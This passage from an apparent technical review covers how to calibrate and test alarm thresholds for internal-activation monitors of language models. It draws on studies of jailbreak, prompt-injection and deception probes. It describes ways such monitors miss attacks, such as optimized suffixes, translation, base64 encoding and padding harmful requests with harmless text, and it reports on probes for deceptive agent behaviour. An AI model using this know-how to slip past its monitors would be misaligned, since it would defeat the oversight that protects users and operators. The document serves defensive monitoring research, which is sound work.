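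Real traffic has the right mixture by construction, but it may contain attacks. If an operator sets the threshold so that a share α of all conversations raise an alarm, and a share π of them are harmful, then

α = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

Harmful conversations in the calibration data count toward the false-positive budget, so the threshold ends up too high. In the earlier Gaussian example, a clean 1% threshold is 2.33 and catches 75% of harmful inputs. If one calibration conversation in 200 is harmful, the threshold rises to about 2.48, which lowers the FPR to 0.66% and the TPR to 70%. This error is tolerable, but it becomes serious when the harmful share is close to the budget and the monitor catches most of the harmful conversations.

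Filtering out suspicious conversations before calibration can cause the opposite error. A filter that removes attacks also removes benign conversations that look like them, and those belong in the top 1% that sets the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each evaluation example's stakes from 1 to 10 and dropped those rated 4 to 7. This makes the labels cleaner, but the remaining low-stakes examples are easier than real ones, so a threshold set on them would probably be too low. A light filter may do little harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts with explicit jailbreak markers from WildChat, the FPR they measured on it barely changed. But automatic classifiers assigned WildChat's benign labels, so subtler attacks may have remained in both the filtered and unfiltered versions.

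Real traffic is the best default calibration data for a monitor of conversations, with a human check of the highest-scoring examples. This check takes little time because only a few examples near the top determine the threshold. For a 1% threshold on 1,000 conversations, a reviewer might read the top 30.

### Matching the format and separating the data

A score depends on the chat template, system prompt, layer and pooling rule as well as the text, so these need to be the same for the calibration examples as for live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on scores averaged over a sliding window of 16 tokens but monitor with an exponential moving average, which needs less memory. The threshold therefore has to be based on the highest value the moving average reaches during an answer. They also report that infrastructure bugs sometimes created effective jailbreaks, which is a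 good reason to compute calibration scores with the production code.

Small changes in wording can lower a probe's accuracy. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested a probe that reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. They retrained the probe for two other wordings, one asking whether the answer was honest and the other whether it was truthful, and set each threshold in the same way. The median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82 for the original wording and 0.79 for each alternative, where balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers classified correctly. For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, it fell from 0.87 to 0.73 with the "honest" wording. The probes were retrained for each wording, so accuracy could be lower if an old threshold were applied to a new wording.

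Calibration examples must also be new to the probe. Training lowers the probe's scores on the benign examples it uses, so a threshold set on those examples would be too low for new ones. Splitting a dataset by row doesn't always prevent this, because one request can appear in several rows. In a public benchmark for predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in the test set also occurred in the official training set, including 52 in the part Gao had reserved for calibration. Gao therefore reports separate results for the other 762. An operator should split by underlying request, user or task, and keep a third benign set to measure the FPR once the threshold is final.

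### Choosing the false-positive budget

The acceptable false positive rate depends on how many false alarms the operator can handle. If the monitor screens a million benign requests a day and reviewers can check 1,000 false alarms a day, the rate can be at most 0.1%. A first-stage filter can have a much higher rate, and McKenzie and colleagues consider 20% to 40% reasonable.

The detection rate can change sharply with the FPR budget. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes for deceptive behaviour by AI agents that use tools. Its probe for falsification detected 56.8% of the runs that contained it when the threshold was set for a 2% FPR on neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold was set for 1%. An operator who sees such figures before choosing a budget may be tempted to pick the one that makes the monitor look best. To prevent this, Gao fixed each budget in advance, together with a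 minimum TPR of 80%.

### The quantile and its sampling error

The threshold τ can be set to the r-th highest score among m benign calibration examples. If the monitor raises an alarm only when s > τ and no two scores are equal, exactly r − 1 of those examples trigger an alarm. Allowing false alarms on 1% of 1,000 benign prompts makes r about 10, so replacing a few unusual prompts can move the threshold.

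The FPR in the whole benign population is unknown, but probability theory gives the range in which it is likely to fall. For each calibration example, consider the share of the population that scores higher. If the scores are continuous and the examples are independent draws, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The FPR at the r-th highest score is then the r-th smallest of m such random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

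FPR ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1)

If the threshold is the r-th highest of m calibration scores, the false positive rate (FPR) has a mean of r / (m + 1) and, for a small FPR budget, a standard deviation of about √r / m. With the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the FPR averages 1.0% and lies between 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of calibration samples. With the second-highest of 200, the average is also 1.0%, but the range is 0.1% to 2.8%. The relative error is about 1/√r, so halving it at the same FPR budget takes four times as many prompts.

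This error matters when researchers judge whether a threshold has transferred. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 Dolly prompts to set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate and 500 prompts to test it. They calculated that the measured rate could reach about 9% by chance even if both sets came from the same population, so they treat only higher rates as clear evidence of a failed transfer.

### The smallest sample that can certify a threshold

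Setting the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 calibration scores gives an FPR of 1% on average, but the true rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration samples. An operator who must keep the true rate within 1% needs a stricter rule, and Gao uses one from statistics that predates language models.

Let c be the score that exactly 1% of the benign population exceeds. The strictest threshold a sample can supply is its highest score. That threshold is too low only if all m scores fall below c. Each does so with probability 0.99, so for independent examples the probability is 0.99ᵐ. It drops below 5% at m = 299. For a general budget α and a permitted failure probability δ, the smallest sample is

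m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ = 5%, this gives 59 examples for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer examples, even setting the threshold at the highest score in the sample is not enough to certify the budget at 95% confidence.

A larger sample allows a lower threshold. The r-th highest score is too low if fewer than r of the m scores exceed c, which has probability

Σ (m choose k) αᵏ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to r − 1

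The operator takes the largest r for which this sum is at most 5%. The table shows the results of this rule for a 1% budget. Its last column gives the TPR at the average FPR in the Gaussian example. In that example, a threshold with an FPR of exactly 1% has a TPR of 75%.

| Independent benign examples | Score used as the threshold | Average FPR | TPR in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 or fewer | none | – | – |
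| 299 | highest | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 66% |
| 3,000 | 21st highest | 0.70% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 73% |

Calibrating on the minimum sample is thus a poor choice, because it certifies the budget but loses much of the detection that a larger sample would allow.

The 95% means that if many operators each collected a fresh calibration sample and applied this rule, at least 95% of them would get a true FPR within the budget. The guarantee applies only to benign inputs from the same population as the sample, and it doesn't cover the TPR. When the sample is too small, Gao's rule sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. This happened in a test with browser agents, where only 23 independent benign task templates were available for calibration and even a 10% budget requires 29. Gao reports this as an abstention instead of an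 FPR of zero.

Setting a separate threshold for each domain multiplies the number of calibration examples needed. Operators may still want to do it, because a single pooled threshold can meet its false-alarm budget overall and still raise too many false alarms in one domain. In another of Gao's agent tests, a text-based monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of all benign cases but on 14.3% of those from a Slack environment. The Slack figure comes from two false alarms in 14 cases, far too few cases to certify a threshold for Slack alone. With a 1% budget per domain, ten domains need at least 299 examples each, or 2,990 in total. Even then, the chance that at least one of the ten thresholds exceeds its budget can be as high as 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten together, an operator needs about 528 examples per domain.

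Domain thresholds also create a security risk, because the monitor must classify each input by domain and an attacker may be able to disguise a request so that it falls under the most lenient threshold. They make the most sense when the product fixes the domain, as with a separate coding tool, and when each domain has thousands of benign examples.

### Ties and repeated rows

Tied scores are common in monitors built on SAE features, because a feature's strength is zero on most inputs. Suppose a feature is active on 5 of 1,000 benign prompts, so the tenth-highest score is zero. If the monitor raises an alarm when s > 0, the FPR on those prompts is 0.5%, but if it raises an alarm when s ≥ 0, it flags every prompt. With the strict inequality, the order-statistic bound remains valid for tied scores, although the true FPR may be well below the budget. Gao's earlier records used the non-strict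 comparison, but Gao corrected it before publication and confirmed that no test decision changed.

Repeated rows can make a calibration set seem larger than it is. If 50 benign tasks are each run 20 times, with nearly identical scores within each task, the file has 1,000 rows and the tenth-highest score looks like a 1% threshold. But the 20 highest rows all come from one task, so the threshold is effectively the highest of 50 independent scores. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the false-positive rate is 5.8% or less. Real repetitions vary more than this, so the effective number of examples usually lies between the number of tasks and the number of rows. It is safer to count each independent task, conversation or user once, using its highest benign score if any one of its rows can raise an alarm.

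### How four published monitors set their thresholds

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deception and set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat responses. They reported a true positive rate of at least 96%. Cooney and colleagues tried to replicate this and found that the released code did not match the described method. The method averages the token scores in each response, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead pooled the tokens from all responses and used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. When they corrected this, the true positive rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

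Since detection fell, the corrected threshold must have been higher, and the original one had probably allowed more than 1% of responses to raise false alarms. A higher threshold is surprising because averaging normally smooths out extreme token scores. Short responses could explain it. Suppose 98 responses of 200 tokens score near zero and two responses of five tokens score very high. The short responses make up 2% of the responses but only 0.05% of the tokens, so they can raise the 99th percentile of response scores without affecting the 99th percentile of token scores. Cooney and colleagues add that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, with small choices such as which layer to use causing large changes in detection. Cooney and colleagues set their own thresholds for a 1% alarm rate on Alpaca responses.

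McKenzie and colleagues report that their best high-stakes probe caught 43% of cases at a 1% FPR, against 55% for the best language model they prompted or fine-tuned for the task. These figures are points on ROC curves for labelled evaluation data, so they indicate what a well-placed threshold could achieve, not how a threshold fixed beforehand on other data would perform. Their two-stage system didn't use a fixed threshold either. It sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a larger model, and they suggest that a deployed system could estimate the median from its most recent scores. This rule fixes the share of traffic sent to the larger model, and so roughly how much compute that model uses, but it doesn't fix the FPR. They chose the median over a score of 0.5 because the probe's outputs were poorly calibrated as probabilities and mostly understated the stakes.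 They caution that a real deployment would look very different.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that the model misdescribes it. SAEgis selects 256 SAE features that are stronger on altered images, computes the average number active per image token, and raises an alarm when that average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 98th percentile on only 100 clean calibration images, chosen to give a 2% FPR. If two of the 100 exceed the threshold, the true FPR averages 3% and could plausibly range from 0.6% to 7%. The published precision and recall imply between zero and five false alarms per 100 clean test images from the same dataset, which fits that range.

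The threshold sometimes failed badly on images from another dataset. With features and threshold taken from everyday images, SAEgis had a precision of 69.1% on medical images altered by one attack method, which implies about 41 false alarms on 100 clean images. The clean medical images had activated more of the selected features than the everyday ones. When the developers selected the features using a different attack, clean medical images scored lower than everyday ones. The detector then raised only about one false alarm but missed 34 of the 100 altered images. An operator could not have predicted the direction of the error from the change of subject alone, because it also depended on the selected features. Averaging the counts from three layers reduced the problem, with about 13 false alarms in the first case.

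Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had far more data. For most of the experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they set thresholds to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, which has about a million conversations. Certifying that rate takes only about 3,000 independent examples, so sampling error need not be a concern there. But at thresholds that gave equal refusal rates on WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Scientists are the users most likely to suffer from false alarms in a system that screens for chemical and biological weapons.

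In an earlier two-stage version built from text classifiers, only the second stage's threshold was set using WildChat. The researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of deliberate attacks by internal red-teamers. This fixes the TPR and accepts whatever FPR results, which reverses the usual procedure. The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. How well its threshold holds depends on how closely future attacks resemble past ones, so new styles of attack are the main threat to it.

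The final system's second stage combines the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, with a fine-tuned classifier's score. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how they set the thresholds of the two stages. The system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which it flagged queries without blocking them. The rate is a share of all traffic, which was not labelled to separate false alarms from real attacks. If harmful queries are a negligible part of traffic, the FPR can be at most about 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a corresponding figure of 0.38% for the first generation of the system, measured as the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations. That increase is only about 19 conversations, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%, which is still clearly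 above 0.05%.

### What to record

Other people can check a threshold only if they know how the operator obtained it. Cooney and colleagues could find the pooling error because the code was public. Tehabsim and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published setting of the jailbreak detector MTK, because its release left out the thresholding procedure.

Gao's audit gives a useful list of what to record. It includes the versions of the model and probe, the layer, the pooling rule and the prompt template. For the threshold, it includes the number of independent benign examples, the rank of the chosen score, the upper confidence bound on the FPR, and the treatment of ties. Gao also keeps failed runs in the record and stores cryptographic hashes of the data splits and thresholds, so that nobody can change them unnoticed after seeing the test results. An operator should add the source and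 dates of the calibration data and any filters applied. If false alarms later rise, the operator can use these records to rescore the original examples and find out whether the inputs or the monitor changed.

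## Testing the threshold on real users' prompts and jailbreaks

A threshold that stays within its target false-alarm rate on held-out calibration data can still exceed it on benign prompts from another source. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the most direct test of this for jailbreak detectors. They set each threshold for a 5% FPR by applying the usual quantile rule to 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction set, then counted false alarms on ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts.

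Four of their detectors use a model's internals. One is a linear probe on activations. HiddenDetect scores hidden states by their resemblance to refusal. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces in the model with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. The fifth detector, a baseline called windowed perplexity, measures how improbable each stretch of the prompt is. They ran all five on the 7- or 8-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

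### False alarms on real users' prompts

The table gives the FPR on 500 ToxicChat prompts, where the intended rate was 5%.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

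Nineteen of the 20 combinations exceed 5%, and 16 exceed the roughly 9% that chance could produce with 200 calibration prompts. On WildChat, 19 of 20 again exceed 5%. HiddenDetect on Mistral is the exception both times, because it raised too few alarms.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether the small size of the Dolly set explained its threshold's higher FPR. They calibrated MTK on subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set, and the FPR stayed below that of the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

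The linear probe's training data includes Dolly prompts, which MTK also uses as reference prompts. That can't fully explain why the scores exceeded the budget, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity use no Dolly prompts and mostly exceeded it too. Real users' prompts seem to differ from curated instructions in ways that affect very different kinds of score. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat likewise worked better on ToxicChat, although neither transferred exactly. An operator without traffic of their own would probably do better to calibrate on another chatbot's traffic than on a curated set.

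### What a correct threshold costs in detection

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on the other 500. MTK's FPR ranged from 3.2% to 5.4%, close to the budget, but the higher thresholds also let more attacks through.

They measured detection on twelve families of jailbreak. Some add an optimized suffix to a harmful request, and others translate it into Zulu, split it into innocent-looking parts, or have a second language model rewrite it until it works. The linear probe's average detection across the families was as follows.

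| Model | Dolly threshold, 5% | ToxicChat threshold, 5% | ToxicChat threshold, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

On Llama-2, the probe caught 95.4% of attacks at the Dolly threshold, but it also flagged one in five real users' prompts. Resetting the threshold to the operator's target false positive rate lowered detection to 70.5%. HiddenDetect's Dolly threshold on Mistral was instead too strict, and resetting it raised detection from 3.7% to 9.4%, which is still very poor.

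The best detector can depend on the budget. On Llama-3, MTK caught more attacks than the linear probe at the 5% budget (74.2% against 68.3%) but far fewer at 1% (17.4% against 41.6%). No internal detector averaged more than 41.6% at the 1% budget on any model. These averages weight each family equally, although one has 19 prompts and several have 500, so they don't predict the share of attacks a deployed monitor would catch.

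*When Benchmarks Lie* found a similar drop with a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, tested on datasets left out of training. The probe caught 62.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 4.4%, 55.6% at 3.0% and 20.4% at 0.4%. A detection rate published for a 5% false positive rate is therefore a poor guide for an operator who can tolerate only 0.5%.

### Why AUROC hides the missed attacks

In the earlier example, MTK on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of suffix attacks called SAA, but caught only 11.4% of them at the threshold for a 5% FPR. Both numbers can be right because AUROC is the average, over all attacks, of the share of benign prompts that score lower than the attack. If every attack outscores 94% of benign prompts, AUROC is 0.94. But an attack must outscore 95% of benign prompts to cross the 5% FPR threshold, so the monitor catches none of them.

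The SAA scores on Llama-2 are close to this extreme, because allowing false alarms on 11 more of the 500 benign test prompts was enough to catch every attack. If benign and harmful scores followed Gaussian curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would imply about 72% detection at a 5% FPR. On Llama-3, the family's AUROC of 0.918 would imply about 63% under the same assumption, but MTK caught 0.2%.

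Other prompt families showed the same problem as SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20% at the 5% budget. They found at least one in 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model. When SAA was left out, nine combinations still had at least one, and in eight of those the Zulu translations were among the missed families.

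The original SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so the result might have depended on that request. To check, the researchers attached the published suffixes to 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests, so the suffixes caused the drop. On Vicuna, it caught 1.8% with the suffixes and only 6.7% without them, which suggests that MTK detects the requests themselves poorly on that model.

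Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at a 1% budget, because the suffixes are improbable text. But averaged over all twelve families, it caught at most 17.1% at that budget. It could supplement an activation monitor, but it misses most jailbreaks written in fluent language.

### Which failures a new threshold can repair

Low detection on unfamiliar inputs can have two causes. In a ranking failure, harmful inputs don't score reliably above benign ones, so no threshold separates them. In an operating-point failure, harmful inputs generally score above benign ones, but the threshold is too high to catch the attacks.

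HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had a ranking failure on SAA. Its AUROC was 0.090, so the attacks usually scored below benign prompts. The linear probe on the same model had an AUROC of 0.586, not much better than chance. MTK's misses on the two Llama models were operating-point failures. Its threshold already gave roughly the intended FPR, so changing it to catch more attacks would also cause more false alarms.

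*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) gives examples of both failures in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model processes, such as an email. These detectors classify text rather than another model's activations, so they are indirect evidence about activation monitors. Biswas set each detector's threshold for a 1% FPR on standalone benign prompts, then applied it unchanged to emails and tables.

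One classifier, ProtectAI-v2, flagged 39.7% of the benign documents and missed 69.3% of the documents containing an instruction that diverts the model from its task, for example by making it answer in emoji. When Biswas reset the threshold to give a 1% FPR on the benign documents, the classifier missed 99.3% of the attacks. Its AUROC was 0.424, which is worse than chance, so the failure was in how it ranked the documents. It had caught some attacks at the old threshold because it flagged many documents in general.

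Biswas also prompted a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether each input contained an injection. At its old threshold, the model missed 80.5% of the same attacks, but its FPR was only 0.1% and its AUROC was 0.909. The operator could lower this threshold considerably before the FPR reached the 1% budget. The AUROC doesn't show how many attacks the lower threshold would catch, because that depends on how many attacks score higher than nearly all benign inputs.

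Biswas tried to predict the damage from how different the new inputs look, by training a classifier on sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) to tell the original attacks from those in each new dataset. It separated them almost perfectly for all three datasets, including a jailbreak dataset on which the three text classifiers missed only 1% to 14% of attacks. Because this measure was near its maximum for every dataset, it could not predict where the damage would be worse, though a finer measure might. For now, an operator who finds that new inputs look unfamiliar still has to measure the error rates.

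To tell the two failures apart, the operator needs labelled benign and harmful inputs of the new kind. They can set a threshold at the intended FPR on some of the new benign inputs, then measure the FPR and detection rate on the remaining inputs. Resetting the threshold is enough if detection recovers, but if it stays low, the operator needs a score that better separates harmful inputs from benign ones, or has to accept more false alarms.

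### When the old threshold is too strict

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested fixed thresholds on a harmfulness score computed from attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They inserted three trained vectors into the system prompt and recorded how strongly each attention head drew on them at the end of the user's prompt. An ensemble of decision trees converted these weights into the score. The method is closely related to an activation probe, but it uses attention weights instead of hidden states.

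The score was trained on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on 500 of its safe prompts. On other BeaverTails prompts, the false positive rate was 1.2%. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and similar-looking benign prompts, it fell to 0.2%, but the monitor caught only 3% of the jailbreaks. A threshold fitted to WildJailbreak would have caught 25%. On a third dataset, JailbreakBench, every score was below the 1% threshold, so the monitor would have flagged nothing.

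This is the opposite of what happened when thresholds moved from Dolly to ToxicChat. The calibration data may explain the difference. Dolly consists of everyday tasks, whereas safe prompts in a safety dataset probably often touch on dangerous subjects and so score higher. An operator who sees few false alarms might think the monitor is performing well when it has almost stopped working.

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings do. On WildJailbreak, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. At a fixed threshold, the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Moving only the threshold raised F1 to 0.664. But F1 also changes with the share of harmful inputs in a dataset. When the researchers gave the two classes equal weight and chose the original threshold on that basis, F1 on WildJailbreak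 was 0.790, against 0.796 for the best possible threshold. Much of the apparent threshold failure in F1 therefore came from the mix of classes. The mix can't explain the fall in TPR to 3%, because TPR doesn't depend on it.

A large enough change of format also destroyed the monitor's ranking of harmful prompts above harmless ones. When Luo and colleagues encoded both kinds of prompt in base64, AUROC dropped to 0.51. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, it was 0.85 to 0.89, because the score reflected the encoding. A test that changes only the harmful prompts can therefore make a failed monitor look usable.

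Their results also depended on the classifier. Linear classifiers trained on the same attention data matched the decision trees on BeaverTails, the original dataset, with an AUROC near 0.98. Across the shifted datasets, the linear classifiers averaged 0.55 and 0.64, while the trees averaged 0.75.

### Harmless requests about dangerous subjects

Security researchers, content moderators and doctors often ask about the same subjects as people with harmful plans. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests whether activation probes can tell such requests apart, using pairs of similar requests on the same topic. One request in each pair asks for harmful help, and the other asks for help with legitimate work. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each by hand.

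Schwarz trained probes for five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests, and set each threshold at the score that about 95% of harmful examples exceed. On XSTest, a test set for detecting over-cautious classifiers, these thresholds gave a false positive rate of at most 1.2%. On the harmless requests from 70 new pairs, the rate was 68.6% to 98.6%. The monitor for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 69 of the 70.

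This was partly a ranking failure. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. Even when Schwarz refitted the thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on others, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one 83% to 93% of the time. But a monitor uses the same threshold for every topic, and a harmless question about malware can easily score higher than a harmful question about another topic.

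A different fitting method changed the type of error. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same activations, flagged at most 21.4% of the harmless requests but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. Better training data helped more. Schwarz built probes for three of the models from about 3,000 reviewed requests in 43 categories. The best of these methods reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the pairs. At thresholds fixed beforehand, these probes caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the harmful requests but flagged 12.9% to 25.7% of the harmless ones. The same thresholds had flagged only one of 479 harmless requests in the collection's own validation set.

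The pairs are synthetic and deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. Such requests add little to the overall FPR where they are rare, but a security researcher might find most requests blocked. Testing on XSTest alone would have missed this problem, because the rate there was low. The probes trained on the broad mix used only the first 64 tokens of each request, without a chat template, so a production monitor might do better or worse.

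### Catching attacks that would have failed anyway

A TPR on jailbreak prompts measures the share of attempts that the monitor flags, but many attempts would fail anyway because the model refuses. The monitor adds protection only when it catches attempts that would otherwise succeed. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore describe their TPR as detection of attack prompts, not as harm prevented. They checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three contained help someone could act on.

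Luo and colleagues measured successful and failed attacks separately. They took 100 harmful requests, put each into one of five jailbreak templates, and had Llama-3.1-8B answer them. An automated judge counted 27 successes. At a threshold with a 5.7% false positive rate, the harmfulness score flagged 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. A successful attack scored higher than a failed one 22% of the time.

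Luo and colleagues also put harmless requests into the templates. Their published averages imply that a template lowered the scores of harmful requests by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised those of harmless requests by about 0.03. In a version of the score without the inserted vectors, harmful requests fell by about 0.14 and harmless ones rose by about 0.20. Shifts like these can make a fixed threshold miss more attacks and raise more false alarms at the same time.

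The score still reduced successful attacks from 27 to 23, about 2.6 times the reduction expected from random blocking with the same share of false alarms. The model's internals contained better information, since a classifier trained on the same attention data to predict success instead of harmful intent reached an AUROC of 0.930 on requests it had not seen. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 successes. Several other internal scores showed the same pattern on Llama, but results were close to chance on Mistral, which already complied with 68% of the harmful requests without any template.

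One reason for such a pattern may be that internal scores partly reflect the model's decision to refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) tested this on reworded requests, persuasive framing and jailbreak templates. The best internal signal, taken just before the model starts to answer, caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. But the gain followed the model's refusal decision, and part of it came from refusals that the automatic text matching missed. An operator should therefore also report the TPR on attacks the model complied with, since a monitor that mostly detects refusals adds little to the model's own defence.

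### How reference data change the result

Resetting a threshold leaves the score itself unchanged, but the score also depends on data. MTK makes this dependence easy to trace. At each layer, it finds the k benign reference prompts nearest to the new prompt and computes

r = (k + 1) / 2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / k

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious reference prompts nearer than the j-th nearest benign one, and r is the average rank of the k nearest benign prompts when all the reference prompts are sorted by distance. If k = 2 and the sorted order is benign, malicious, malicious, benign, the ranks are 1 and 4, so r is 2.5. An anomaly detector then scores how unusual the sequence of r values across the layers is compared with the sequences for benign prompts.

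Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference prompts at random while keeping the test prompts and the rest of the detector fixed. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw. In a related test across 50 random seeds, average AUROC changed little, but the seeds configured in MTK's public release ranked first on three models and second on the fourth. The researchers don't infer why those seeds were chosen, but results from a single seed are clearly weak evidence of what another operator would get.

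They also replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts in the reference set with prompts resembling SAA attacks, resetting the threshold each time. Detection of SAA at the 5% budget rose from 0.2% to 100% on Llama-3 and from 1.1% to 100% on Vicuna. Replacing the same number with ordinary malicious prompts had almost no effect on detection for either model.

The same change lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7% on Llama-3 and from 56.3% to 49.2% on Vicuna. On Mistral, SAA detection also fell, from 43.8% to 32.4%, and detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding examples of a newly discovered attack is a natural response to a miss, but the operator then has to retest every other family as well as the FPR.

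All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards, so these results don't show how large the errors would be in a frontier model. The attacks were published prompts that nobody had adjusted to evade the detectors. Attackers who adapt to a monitor can lower its detection rate considerably more.

### Extra SAE features on jailbreaks

Monitors built on SAE features face similar problems, since a jailbreak can change which features are active. Suresh and colleagues ran nearly 10,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak through Llama 3.1 8B and compared those that succeeded with those the model refused. They picked the 100 features most correlated with success and counted how many were active on the last token of each prompt. The average was 10.2 for successful jailbreaks and 5.3 for failed ones. Some difference was expected because they chose these features for their correlation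 with success, but the total number of active features, which didn't depend on that selection, was also higher for successful jailbreaks.

This might suggest using the number of active features as an alarm, but the study compared jailbreaks only with other jailbreaks, so it gives no FPR. Its typo experiments suggest that harmless but unusual text would also raise the count. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when at least 11 of 100 chosen features are active, and the count on ordinary benign prompts follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 5. The FPR is then 1.4%. If messier benign prompts raise the mean by 30%, to 6.5, the FPR rises to 6.7%. Real features tend to fire together, which would make high counts more common than this model predicts.

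A threshold on a single feature for harmful content has a different weakness, because the extra features on a jailbreak may not include that one, and its strength may change. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared features on the same words of a harmful request, alone and inside a jailbreak template. They selected the features whose strengths changed consistently across 2,020 such pairs. Shifting those features back toward their values without the template made all four tested models safer, even against types of jailbreak not used for the selection. The changes therefore seem to affect whether a jailbreak works. Effective protection often required adjusting tens or hundreds of features, so a threshold on one feature, fitted to plainly worded requests, may miss much of what a jailbreak changes.

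Assogba and colleagues discarded any feature that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, because such changes probably came from the style of the templates. This makes sense for choosing which features to adjust, but a monitor that used those features could raise false alarms, since a harmless request in the same template would probably change them too. An operator can check for this by putting harmless requests into known jailbreak templates and counting how many cross the threshold.

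## Testing the threshold on long inputs and agent runs

The prompts in those tests were mostly short, but monitors also have to score whole code repositories and agent runs with dozens of steps. A longer input can change the score even if nothing in it is harmful, because the pooling rule has more tokens to combine. Agent runs are also difficult because the monitor may apply its threshold many times during one task.

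### How pooling ties a threshold to length

Suppose a monitor uses the maximum token score, and the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of benign 200-token prompts raise an alarm. If token scores are independent and all follow the same distribution, a benign prompt k times as long raises an alarm with probability

FPR = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

This is 9.6% at 2,000 tokens and 63% at 20,000.

Real tokens are correlated, so these figures are only an illustration. But correlation between neighbouring tokens isn't enough to stop the FPR from rising with length. If token scores moved together in blocks of 50, the 20,000-token prompt would still have 100 times as many blocks as the 200-token one, and the FPR would still be 63%. The FPR grows more slowly with length if scores vary mainly from one document to another, so that a prompt with a low-scoring opening tends to score low throughout.

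If the token scores are also Gaussian, the operator can restore the 1% FPR at 20,000 tokens by raising the threshold from 3.9 to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean token score. But a harmful passage that peaks at 4.5 standard deviations would then raise an alarm in a short prompt and not in a long one. An attacker could avoid the alarm by padding a harmful request with harmless text.

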